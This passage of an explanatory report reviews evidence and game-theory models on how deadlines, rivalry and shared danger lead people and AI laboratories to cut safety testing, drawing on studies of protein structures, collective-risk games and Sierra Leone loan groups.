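The true effect of pressure could be larger than 12 per cent. Some firms must have cut safety spending and still missed the forecast, and the comparison group includes them. Firms trying to look good may also record fewer of their injuries.

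### Racing to publish a protein structure

The effect of rivalry is harder to measure, because companies seldom reveal how worried they are about a competitor. Structural biologists, who work out the 3D shapes of proteins, leave a better record. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, fit a model to the resulting pattern, and deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 of these structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

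The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the result, which gives a rough measure of how long the work took. It also scores every structure on how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them. These scores don't depend on how important the protein is, so a researcher can use them to compare the quality of the work on important and unimportant proteins.

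Fear of a rival makes scientists hurry, but the archive does not record that fear. Hill and Stein therefore estimated how attractive each protein had looked beforehand. They used features such as its type, its species and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the finished work. As expected, attractive proteins drew more rivals. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were in a race almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent at the 10th percentile. Teams finished the more attractive proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

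Even if important proteins are harder to work on, that seems to explain little of the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only a tenth. It also appeared when they compared different projects by the same lead scientist, so it does not come mainly from careless people choosing famous proteins.

For a stronger test, they turned to publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, whereas other laboratories published on 83 per cent, so they had much less reason to care about being first. If important proteins were just harder, the quality of the public groups' work should have fallen as steeply as everyone else's. The study's estimates imply these changes between the least and most attractive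 proteins:

| Who did the work | Change in time taken | Change in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| University and company laboratories | 2.5 months less | −0.65 |
| Publicly funded groups | 1.8 months more | −0.26 |
| Difference | 4.3 months less | −0.39 |

The public groups took slightly longer over important proteins, while the other laboratories rushed them. Hill and Stein subtract one group's change from the other's to remove any difficulty that affects both equally, and they attribute the remaining loss of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this estimate cautious because the public groups may also have cared a little about priority. The subtraction works only if hidden difficulties affected both groups equally, and the groups differed in other ways, since the public ones worked on smaller, simpler proteins and listed about eight authors per structure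 instead of five.

Hill and Stein found almost no difference in quality between proteins that had actually been in a race and those that had not, which fits less well with the other evidence. They attribute this to a poor measure of competition, since a race shows up in the archive only if both teams nearly finished, and a scientist may fear a rival who does not exist. That is plausible, but a poor measure should also have hidden the effect on speed, and the teams in races still finished about five months sooner. Races may happen more often on proteins that are easy to solve well, which would mask a loss of quality. Hill and Stein did find lower quality when they used a different method, which relies on human proteins attracting more competition.

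They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. Some were told at random that a rival was almost certainly working on it, and others that almost certainly nobody was. Those with an imaginary rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned fewer checks, but their score on a list of six precautions was only 3.4 per cent lower. The difference was larger, between 5 and 10 per cent, for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. So the scientists expected to save a third of the time while giving up few of their checks, perhaps by putting other projects aside. Respondents may also overstate how careful they would be. A wider survey of 8,237 scientists across ten fields, including structural biology, gave similar results, though fewer than one in ten of those invited answered.

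The penalty for losing these races is fairly modest. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost received 21 per cent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. If the 0.4 estimate is right, scientists rush even when second place brings most of the rewards of first.

### Competition and conduct in 45 experiments

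Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly than records, but researchers have to decide what counts as competition and what counts as bad behaviour. In one experiment, people who traded in a market were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life than people who decided alone. Later studies with other designs raised doubts about how to interpret this result.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested how much an experiment's design affects its result. They invited research teams to design an online experiment with one competitive condition and one without competition. Ninety-five teams submitted a design, and the organisers drew 50 at random, of which 45 were ready in time. In January 2022 they randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, about 400 to each. The organisers published their analysis plan in advance and reported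 every result, so they could not leave out experiments with disappointing results.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). This is a small effect. If you picked one person from each condition at random, the one facing competition would behave better about 48 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

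The results varied a lot between designs. Competition clearly or probably worsened behaviour in seven of the 45 experiments and improved it in two, and the other 36 had no clear result. With 400 people per experiment, some variation is bound to occur by chance. After allowing for this, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent lie between −0.42 and +0.25, and competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten.

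The average of −0.086 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular kind of competition. A team that ran only one of these experiments could have found moderate harm, a small benefit or no effect, and any of these results could have been correct for its design. Experts could not easily tell which designs to trust, because the teams rated one another's designs before the data came in and the ratings explained almost none of the variation in results. The higher-rated half of the designs provided no clear evidence of harm.

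How AI laboratories compete may therefore matter more than whether they compete. Laboratories racing to release first have a reason to shorten tests, but those competing for customers such as hospitals or banks might have a reason to lengthen them. The participants in these experiments, however, were strangers on the internet playing for small sums, with no colleagues or professional standards to answer to, so the study provides little evidence about how fast a norm weakens inside an organisation.

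### When outside attention improves safety

Financial analysts' forecasts seem to raise injury rates at some firms, but analyst coverage may also lower them. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer work-related injuries at firms that more analysts followed. Those firms also invested more in safety and more often had safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts. Their managers were more likely to bring up safety when discussing results with investors.

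The later journal version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports a stronger link between coverage and safety at firms with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members, where outside scrutiny would add more. It also reports that local analysts had more influence than distant ones, perhaps because they can find out more about a workplace. Analysts may prefer to follow well-run companies, which would explain part of the link. The researchers used methods intended to account for this and still found the link.

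These results are compatible with Caskey and Ozel's. A firm may be safer in general because many analysts watch it, but less safe in a quarter when its earnings are close to the analysts' forecast. Analysts would then improve safety where they can see and reward it, and harm it where they see only the earnings. The same could be true of customers and investors in AI, who can easily check a release date or a capability test score but usually can't tell how hard a red team tried.

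### Which of these settings resembles testing a model before release?

Protein research is the closest match for testing at AI laboratories. In both, skilled people decide how much checking is enough, they work in secret from their rivals, and nobody can easily tell if they stopped early. Hill and Stein expect similar results in other fields that meet three conditions: people agree on which projects are valuable, the loser of a race faces a real penalty, and quality comes from steady work rather than sudden breakthroughs. Frontier laboratories seem to meet the first, since they compete to build the same kinds of model. Nobody has measured the penalty for releasing second. The third probably holds for much capability testing, where more attempts give a better estimate of what a model can do, but a red team's most important discovery may come from one good idea.

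Rushing safety tests on an AI model can do more lasting harm than rushing a protein structure, though. Later teams redid many of the poor structures and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. This was expensive, since a typical structure costs about $120,000 to replicate, but a poor structure harms few people before it is replaced. If a model helps someone attack a hospital network, a better test the following year will not undo the harm.

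Drug review is more like the release decision. Reviewers work to a deadline as they examine evidence about a product that could hurt strangers. But the FDA does not earn money from the drugs it approves, and it can meet a deadline by rejecting an application. A laboratory's executives gain from a release, and they can meet an announced launch date only by launching. If deadlines led to worse decisions at the FDA, they could well do so in a laboratory.

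The injury study is useful mainly because it suggests that firms close to a target cut spending whose benefits nobody will notice that quarter. At an AI laboratory, that could include spending on monitoring the internal use of models. However, the people injured were the firms' own employees, and the study relied on injury data that a regulator collects. The online experiments have the least in common with an AI laboratory.

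None of the four studies measured schedule pressure and competitive pressure together, though laboratories often face both. Hill and Stein mention one case that combined them. During the race to produce a COVID-19 vaccine, AstraZeneca accidentally gave some trial participants half a dose. They think extreme time pressure was the likely cause, and correcting the trial would have meant enrolling new people and starting again. A single case cannot show how common such mistakes are.

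It is unclear whether anyone has assembled a comparable dataset for AI laboratories. Release dates are public, so a researcher could record how soon each model followed or preceded a rival's. Scoring the quality of the testing, as the Protein Data Bank does for structures, would be difficult. Laboratories publish reports on the tests of their major models, but they choose the tests themselves, and a short report might mean that the team was in a hurry or that it saw little to worry about. Press reports of shortened testing describe individual launches and give little information about ordinary ones.

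Even with good scores, there might be too few releases to detect an effect. Suppose that five laboratories each release four major models a year, half of them under heavy pressure, and that pressure lowers the quality of testing by 0.4 standard deviations, as in protein research. A study would need about 98 releases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which would take almost ten years. Detecting the smaller average effect that Huber and colleagues found would take more than two hundred years.

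## Why would laboratories that want safety still race?

In a hypothetical race, two laboratories are building the same kind of model, and each must decide whether to test carefully or go fast without knowing the other's choice. The winner gains 100, and each laboratory loses L if either causes a disaster. A careful winner causes a disaster 2 per cent of the time and a fast winner 20 per cent of the time. Laboratories that make the same choice each win half the time, but a fast laboratory beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. When one is fast and the other careful, the chance of disaster is therefore 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4 per cent. All these numbers are illustrative.

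A laboratory's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning, minus L times the chance of disaster:

| This laboratory | Its rival | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Payoff if L = 100 | Payoff if L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50% | 2% | 48 | 44 |
| Fast | Careful | 80% | 16.4% | 63.6 | 30.8 |
| Careful | Fast | 20% | 16.4% | 3.6 | −29.2 |
| Fast | Fast | 50% | 20% | 30 | −10 |

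At L = 100, a laboratory scores higher by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 63.6 instead of 48 against a careful rival, and 30 instead of 3.6 against a fast one. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both laboratories go fast and get 30 each, although each would get 48 if both took care.

At L = 300, a laboratory with a careful rival does better by taking care (44 against 30.8), so if both are careful, neither gains by speeding up. But if the rival is fast, the laboratory still does better by being fast too, because it loses 10 instead of 29.2. Slowing down alone would give up most of its chance of winning and reduce the risk of disaster only from 20 to 16.4 per cent, because the fast rival would probably win.

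The problem at L = 300 is therefore trust. A laboratory should take care only if it thinks its rival is at least 59 per cent likely to do the same. The ten engineers who cut a test short because each expected the others to do so were in much the same position.

With these odds, speed is always the better choice when L is below about 208, and care is always better when L is above about 833. In between, either can become the settled pattern. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same three possibilities in a more realistic model, where two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of the safety research. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing course alone. If the risk is low, the firms race, and if it is high, racing is not an equilibrium.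 At intermediate risk, both racing and holding back are equilibria. Racing can be an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. These estimates can change which game the laboratories are playing. Two laboratories may also disagree about L. If one thinks L is 100 and the other thinks it is 300, the first will go fast, and the second will too if it knows what the first believes.

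### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, allow any number of teams and any level of care. Their model has these parts:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins.
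- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The "enmity" e runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

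se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams raise the risk because each has less reason to be careful. A little extra speed improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or nine. But with nine rivals it has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, so its own carelessness will seldom cause a disaster.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. These are the chances of disaster that the model gives when µ = 2 and e = 1:

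| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts back on safety to catch up. If all the teams can see one another's capability, the leader only needs to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second team. It can take every precaution when its lead is large, but takes almost none when it is barely ahead.

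Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide their progress until they release a product, because one firm can build a lead before the other reacts. The results differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Laboratories release models repeatedly and watch their rivals, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy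 can make it harder to build trust.

### How careless development spreads

The teams in Armstrong's model all calculate their best choice perfectly, whereas people or companies in evolutionary game theory tend to copy whatever has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to find when safe behaviour is best for everyone and when it spreads.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic game, in which two teams develop AI over many rounds. An unsafe team moves faster, but it may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. In each round the teams share the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed, though customers may find out that a team is unsafe and refuse to use its product.

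A simplified version, with only a final prize, shows why carelessness can spread even when it makes everyone worse off. Suppose careless teams work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, but each has a probability p of losing everything. Each team wins half its races whether all are careful or all are careless. Careless teams finish races 1.5 times as often but keep the prize with probability 1 − p, so each gains 0.75 × (1 − p) on average, compared with 0.5 for a careful team. The teams are therefore better off if all are careful once p is above 33 per cent.

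If half the teams are careful and half careless, a careful team loses to every careless one and splits the wins against other careful ones, so it wins a quarter of its races. A careless team wins three quarters, again at 1.5 times the rate, and earns 1.125 × (1 − p). This is more than the careful team's quarter if p is below 78 per cent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, teams that copy the most successful competitors will become careless, although all of them would do better if they all stayed careful.

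In this version, a disaster hurts only the team that causes it. If it also harms outsiders, carelessness may be bad for society at risks well below 33 per cent, but teams will still copy it. The assumption that teams copy one another also suits large populations better than an industry with a few leading companies, where one company's decision can change everyone's incentives.

### More firms, and why they don't drop out

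In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

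Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that competing companies might cut safety until winning was barely worth it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing past that point, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Adding a third laboratory to the earlier example shows how this can happen. With L = 300 and three fast laboratories, each wins a third of the time and faces a 20 per cent chance of disaster, for an average loss of about 27. But a laboratory that drops out while the other two continue to race loses 60, because it faces the same risk and cannot win the prize. With only two laboratories, dropping out could make sense, since the one left would have nobody to race and could take more care.

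Dziuda gives a similar explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. She argues that companies would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they were in the market, so they might as well stay and hope to win. This would help explain why AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. In September 2026, for example, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the company wanted outside help to slow the competition. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But asking for rules commits a company to little, so such a request is weak evidence of how it would behave if it got them.

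Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few competitors, extra resources may make development safer because firms can afford to spend more on both speed and safety.

The model has important limits. Fudenberg and Koh class it as static, meaning that firms make one decision and cannot respond to what rivals do later. Its result on the number of firms assumes that they share a fixed pool of resources, but a new AI company may attract investors who would not otherwise have funded AI research. It is also hard to tell whether today's industry has passed the critical number, because the answer depends on the size of the prize and the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

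Laboratories in these models race because they want the prize and because they bear only part of the danger they create. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two effects. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of this difference in risk. If the racing laboratories' chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the difference.

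These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, and set the strength of the prize's incentive so that laboratories in the model would race at the assumed speed. If real laboratories go fast for some other reason, such as confidence that they can handle the danger, the model will overstate the prize's effect.

### What people did when they played a race

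Theory predicts what rational companies would do, but people may behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points.

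Choosing Unsafe was faster but put the player's own earnings at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

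The scoring may partly explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. That choice carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback when the maximum is 90 per cent, and about 7 per cent when it is 60. A player who took no more risk than winning required therefore faced almost the same chance of a setback in both groups.

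After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. Most clearly, players tended to follow their opponent. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also chose it more often later.

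The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates associated being behind with slightly fewer unsafe choices.

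The researchers also simulated players who copy their opponent's last move, much as the real participants tended to. Two copiers who both start with Safe, or both with Unsafe, will repeat that choice for the whole race. If laboratories copy one another, their first few releases could matter a lot. However, every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would be without one. Players who chose Unsafe also put only themselves at risk, whereas a serious AI accident could harm others.

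### Would customers, products or staff change the result?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a conflict much like the one in the models: a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But customers may avoid a product they think is unsafe. In the two-laboratory example with L = 100, if customers' distrust lowers a fast laboratory's chance of beating a careful one from 80 per cent to below about 61 per cent, a laboratory does better to take care when its rival does. Below about 58 per cent, it does better to take care even if its rival does not.

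*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) supports part of this objection. In its model, several firms depend on one AI provider. They compete over safety and so invest more in it than would be best for the industry as a whole. But competition also lowers their profits, which leaves them less money for safety.

Safety work can also make a product better. A company that wants to use an AI model to answer customers' questions needs it to follow instructions and avoid embarrassing mistakes, so the developer has a commercial reason to test for both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research into rare catastrophes. This is plausible because customers notice wrong answers much sooner than they notice skipped tests, and because a catastrophe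 would hurt even customers who had chosen the careful laboratory.

Working faster does not always reduce safety, although the models of racing mostly assume it does. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had a rival. The biologists expected to finish much sooner without giving up many checks. An AI laboratory might similarly speed up by hiring more testers or dropping a less important project. This is easier for a rich company, and it helps less with tests that take a long time however many people work on them.

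A laboratory may also take care to avoid losing staff. At L = 100, it gains at most 26.4 by going fast (30 rather than 3.6, when its rival is also fast). If cutting tests would make researchers leave, and replacing them would cost more than that, the laboratory does better by taking care, whatever its rival does. But researchers can only react to a shortened test if they know about it, and they may own company shares that rise in value when the company wins.

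People within a laboratory can disagree about the danger, though all these models treat the laboratory as a single player with a single view. A safety researcher who puts L at 1,000 would choose care in every case in the example, while an executive who puts it at 100 would always choose speed. Both may sincerely want safety. If the executive sets the release date, the laboratory will race even though many of its staff would rather slow down.

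## Does a shared danger strengthen cooperative norms or wear them down?

In the models of racing, each laboratory weighs the harm from a disaster that hurts everyone against its own chance of winning. But facing a danger together may also change what people expect of one another. They might insist that everyone do a fair share, or get used to the danger and stop making the effort. Both could happen in turn, with a norm growing stronger while the danger is new and then weakening even though the danger remains as great. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in experiments, and one team examined five years of records from borrowers who stood to lose their credit together.

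### A game with a shared loss

*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) used a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which each of six players receives 100 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. Nobody gets these contributions back. If the pot reaches 300 points, the players keep whatever they held back. If it falls short, they risk losing all of it, with a 90 per cent chance of loss in the high-risk version of the game and a 60 per cent chance in the low-risk version.

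An equal share is 50 points. Suppose that the other five players each give 50, so the pot already holds 250. The sixth player can then expect the following:

| Sixth player gives | Pot | Expected points left at 90% risk | Expected points left at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 10 | 40 |
| 25 | 275 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 50 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 325 | 25 | 25 |

If the other five players each give 50, the best reply in both versions is to give 50. But if they give nothing, the best reply is to give nothing too, because one player cannot fill the pot alone. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, point out that both patterns are equilibria, as are many others in which players give different amounts that add up to exactly 300.

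A player therefore has to judge what the others will do, and the level of risk changes how much trust she needs. Suppose she thinks the other five will either all give 50 or all give nothing. At 60 per cent risk, she should give 50 only if she thinks there is at least a 67 per cent chance that they will too. At 90 per cent risk, an 11 per cent chance is enough, because holding back is worth so little. The two laboratories in the earlier example had a similar problem of trust when the harm from a disaster was large.

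### Thirty days of shared risk

Most experiments on cooperation last about an hour, which gives a norm little time to form. In 2018, Szekely and colleagues ran theirs for 30 days with 286 people living in Spain. Participants played one round a day for 28 days, in groups that the researchers reshuffled daily. In one session, players faced a high risk for 14 rounds and then a low risk. In a second session three months later, other players faced the low risk first.

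Every day, the researchers also asked players what they expected others to give and what they thought others believed people should give. These are the two beliefs in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. The researchers scored a group's norm as strong if its members' beliefs agreed with one another, were accurate, and pointed to a narrow range of contributions. Random answers would have scored about 0.42.

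Norms were stronger under high risk, with an average score of 0.80 compared with 0.72 under low risk. Average contributions were only slightly higher under high risk (52 points compared with 48), but the difference mattered a lot because groups had to reach a fixed total. Under high risk, 75 per cent of groups reached it, compared with 48 per cent under low risk.

The experiment also provides evidence that expectations affect behaviour. On eight of the days, players said how much they would give in four situations, knowing that one of the answers would count towards their pay:

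| What most of the group gives | What most of the group thinks one should give | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 50 | Less than 50 | 34 |
| At least 50 | Less than 50 | 44 |
| Less than 50 | At least 50 | 49 |
| At least 50 | At least 50 | 52 |

Players responded more to what others thought was right than to what others did. If the same is true in an AI laboratory, telling staff that most colleagues approve of full testing could help even where some have been cutting tests short. On the last day, players could pay to reduce someone else's earnings. They punished people who had given less than 50 much more heavily than those who had given 50, although no rounds were left in which the punishment could benefit them.

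When the risk fell after round 14, the cooperative norm persisted for a while and then weakened. Players who had started with high risk gave an average of 49.3 points in their first low-risk round, compared with 46.7 in the fourteenth round for those who had started with low risk. Over the remaining rounds, contributions in the first session fell by about a third of a point each day, or roughly four points in all.

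In the session where the risk rose, contributions jumped to 52.3 and showed no significant change over the next 14 rounds. The experiment therefore shows erosion after a danger recedes, but not while it stays constant. However, the finding of stability covers only the players who faced the high risk second. Gavrilets and colleagues reanalysed the data and describe contributions and beliefs as declining continuously among those who faced it first. Those players still gave 51.9 points on average in their last high-risk round, slightly more than they needed to, so some of the decline may have been people learning not to waste points.

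### The repeat during the pandemic

In June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, much the same team ran the experiment again with 293 new people from the same Spanish population. Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, expected a real danger outside the game to make people more cooperative inside it. Four of their five advance predictions failed: players did not contribute more, groups did not reach 300 points more often, and neither kind of expectation rose. Norms were slightly stronger, averaging 0.77 instead of 0.75.

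One reason for the lack of change may be that many groups were already giving enough in 2018, and points above the threshold are wasted. The averages also hide opposite changes in the two sessions:

| Session | Risk | Groups reaching 300 in 2018 | Groups reaching 300 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk first | 60% | 49% | 62% |
| | then 90% | 67% | 81% |
| High risk first | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| | then 60% | 47% | 31% |

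In both years and in both orders, groups did better when the risk in the game was higher, so the basic finding of the first experiment held up. The pandemic itself made little difference on average. A danger may change how people do a task only if it is connected to that task, and contributing to the pot could prevent the loss in the game but had no effect on the virus.

When the risk fell in 2020, contributions dropped immediately instead of eroding slowly as they had in 2018. They fell to 45.2, below the level in the other session at the same risk. Vriens and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had taught people to relax their precautions whenever the risk fell, but they had no data to test this. Even in 2018, the slower decline did little to help groups reach the threshold. Only 47 per cent did so after the risk fell, about the same as in the session that had started with low risk and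 had no strong norm.

Gavrilets and colleagues found that after the risk fell, some players kept making fairly large contributions while others cut theirs sharply. A slow decline in the average can therefore hide a split between people who still follow the norm and people who have abandoned it. A laboratory might see the same split after a long period without incidents. Szekely and colleagues suggest that enforcement may matter most when the risk is low, because norms start to weaken then.

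### Borrowers who tired of paying

In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (*Nature*, 2026), Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas studied people who faced a shared loss for much longer and with more at stake. A lender in Sierra Leone made loans to small groups, typically five people who had chosen one another and who ran market stalls, barbershops and similar businesses. Each group had to make a payment every month, and if it did not repay the whole loan, none of its members could borrow again. Each member therefore had a reason to pay a little less than her share and hope the others would cover the rest.

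The records cover 7,108 borrowers in 1,589 groups and 47,931 payments between 2005 and 2011. Sabin and colleagues measured how much of each month's payment arrived within 30 days, and how late the group was in paying anything. On both measures, groups started well and then got worse month by month. Their payments recovered sharply when they began a new loan, then declined again.

Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of the payment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. It then rose by 4.2 points at the start of the next loan. If we include groups that failed, the decline was steeper, and the study's estimates imply that it grew from about 1.7 points a month during the first loan to about 2.9 during the fifth.

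The evidence for the fall and recovery is stronger than the evidence that each fall was faster. A group had to repay reasonably well to get another loan, so its last loan on record was often its worst, which alone could make the decline seem to speed up. Sabin and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 197 groups that received five loans, and the decline sped up there too. But those groups had all repaid their first four loans well enough to get a fifth, and they were included however badly they repaid the fifth.

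This objection applies less to the size of the recoveries, which grew with each new loan even though every group in that comparison had qualified to continue. Payments returned to about the same level each time, so they must have fallen further before each new recovery.

### Fading motivation or careful calculation?

Economists often explain declining cooperation as a sign that people are becoming more rational. Players may start out confused and learn that holding back pays, or they may cooperate at first only to encourage others and plan to stop later. Sabin and colleagues think that neither explanation fits the borrowers, who instead seem to have lost the motivation to keep paying. Their reasons differ for each alternative:

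- **Learning.** A lesson about how to profit from others should last. But payments recovered at each new loan, although the rules were the same and the members had hardly changed.
- **Strategy.** A borrower who plans to default does best to stop paying as soon as she has the money. Many groups instead paid for months and then stopped, so they lost both their payments and their future credit. The lender also set no limit on the number of loans, so there was no known final round in which to cheat.
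- **Inability to pay.** The lender rescheduled loans for groups in real difficulty, and groups that defaulted had rarely used the savings it made them set aside. The second measure counted even tiny payments as an effort, and it declined in the same way. Payments also often rose in the last months of a loan, which would be odd if people had been running out of money.

The researchers also held 73 interviews with borrowers and the lender's staff. Borrowers described other members as "relaxed", "lethargic" and "tired of paying". In 91 per cent of the groups they asked about, at least one member had held back some payments, but few groups collapsed completely. Much more often, someone missed a month and later started paying again. Groups often managed to cope with a house fire or a theft, but had more trouble when a member simply became uncooperative.

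Together, these findings are good evidence against simple calculation. It is less clear that motivation fully explains them. Repenning and Sterman found that factory managers blamed workers for slacking when the real problem was too much work, and borrowers might have misjudged one another in the same way. But the borrowers had an advantage over the managers, since many of them worked in the same market and could see whose business was doing well.

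A long obligation might wear people down in an AI laboratory too. Tests and monitoring have to be repeated for every model, often by the same people, and no single month of effort seems to matter much. The borrowers are more like colleagues on one team than like rival companies. Their experience suggests that a team could become less careful even if everyone on it still understands the danger and nobody is trying to take advantage of the others.

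### How much can reminders do?

Before each new loan, the lender's staff reminded the group that all its members would lose their credit if the group failed to repay. Sabin and colleagues think these reminders helped restore cooperation, and that borrowers gradually got used to them. This would explain why payments recovered each time but then declined faster.

However, the study cannot isolate the effect of the reminder. The borrowers also received new money, an average of 25 days after their last payment, and some groups no longer included a member who had been letting the others down. Any of these changes could have helped. To measure the effect of reminders alone, a lender would have to give them to randomly chosen groups in the middle of a loan. A large company could run a similar test by sending safety reminders to different teams at different times and comparing how many planned checks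 each team completed.

If the researchers are right, a talk about the dangers of AI before each launch would help for a while, but the effect would wear off sooner each time. William & Mary's news release about the research, *New study shows how — and why — cooperation declines over time*, recommends occasional "resets" together with stronger habits and, where possible, automatic contributions. A laboratory's equivalent of an automatic contribution would be a set of tests that starts whenever a new version of a model finishes training. Automation would suit routine capability tests better than red-teaming, which depends on the team's inventiveness.

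### When a threat helps and when it doesn't

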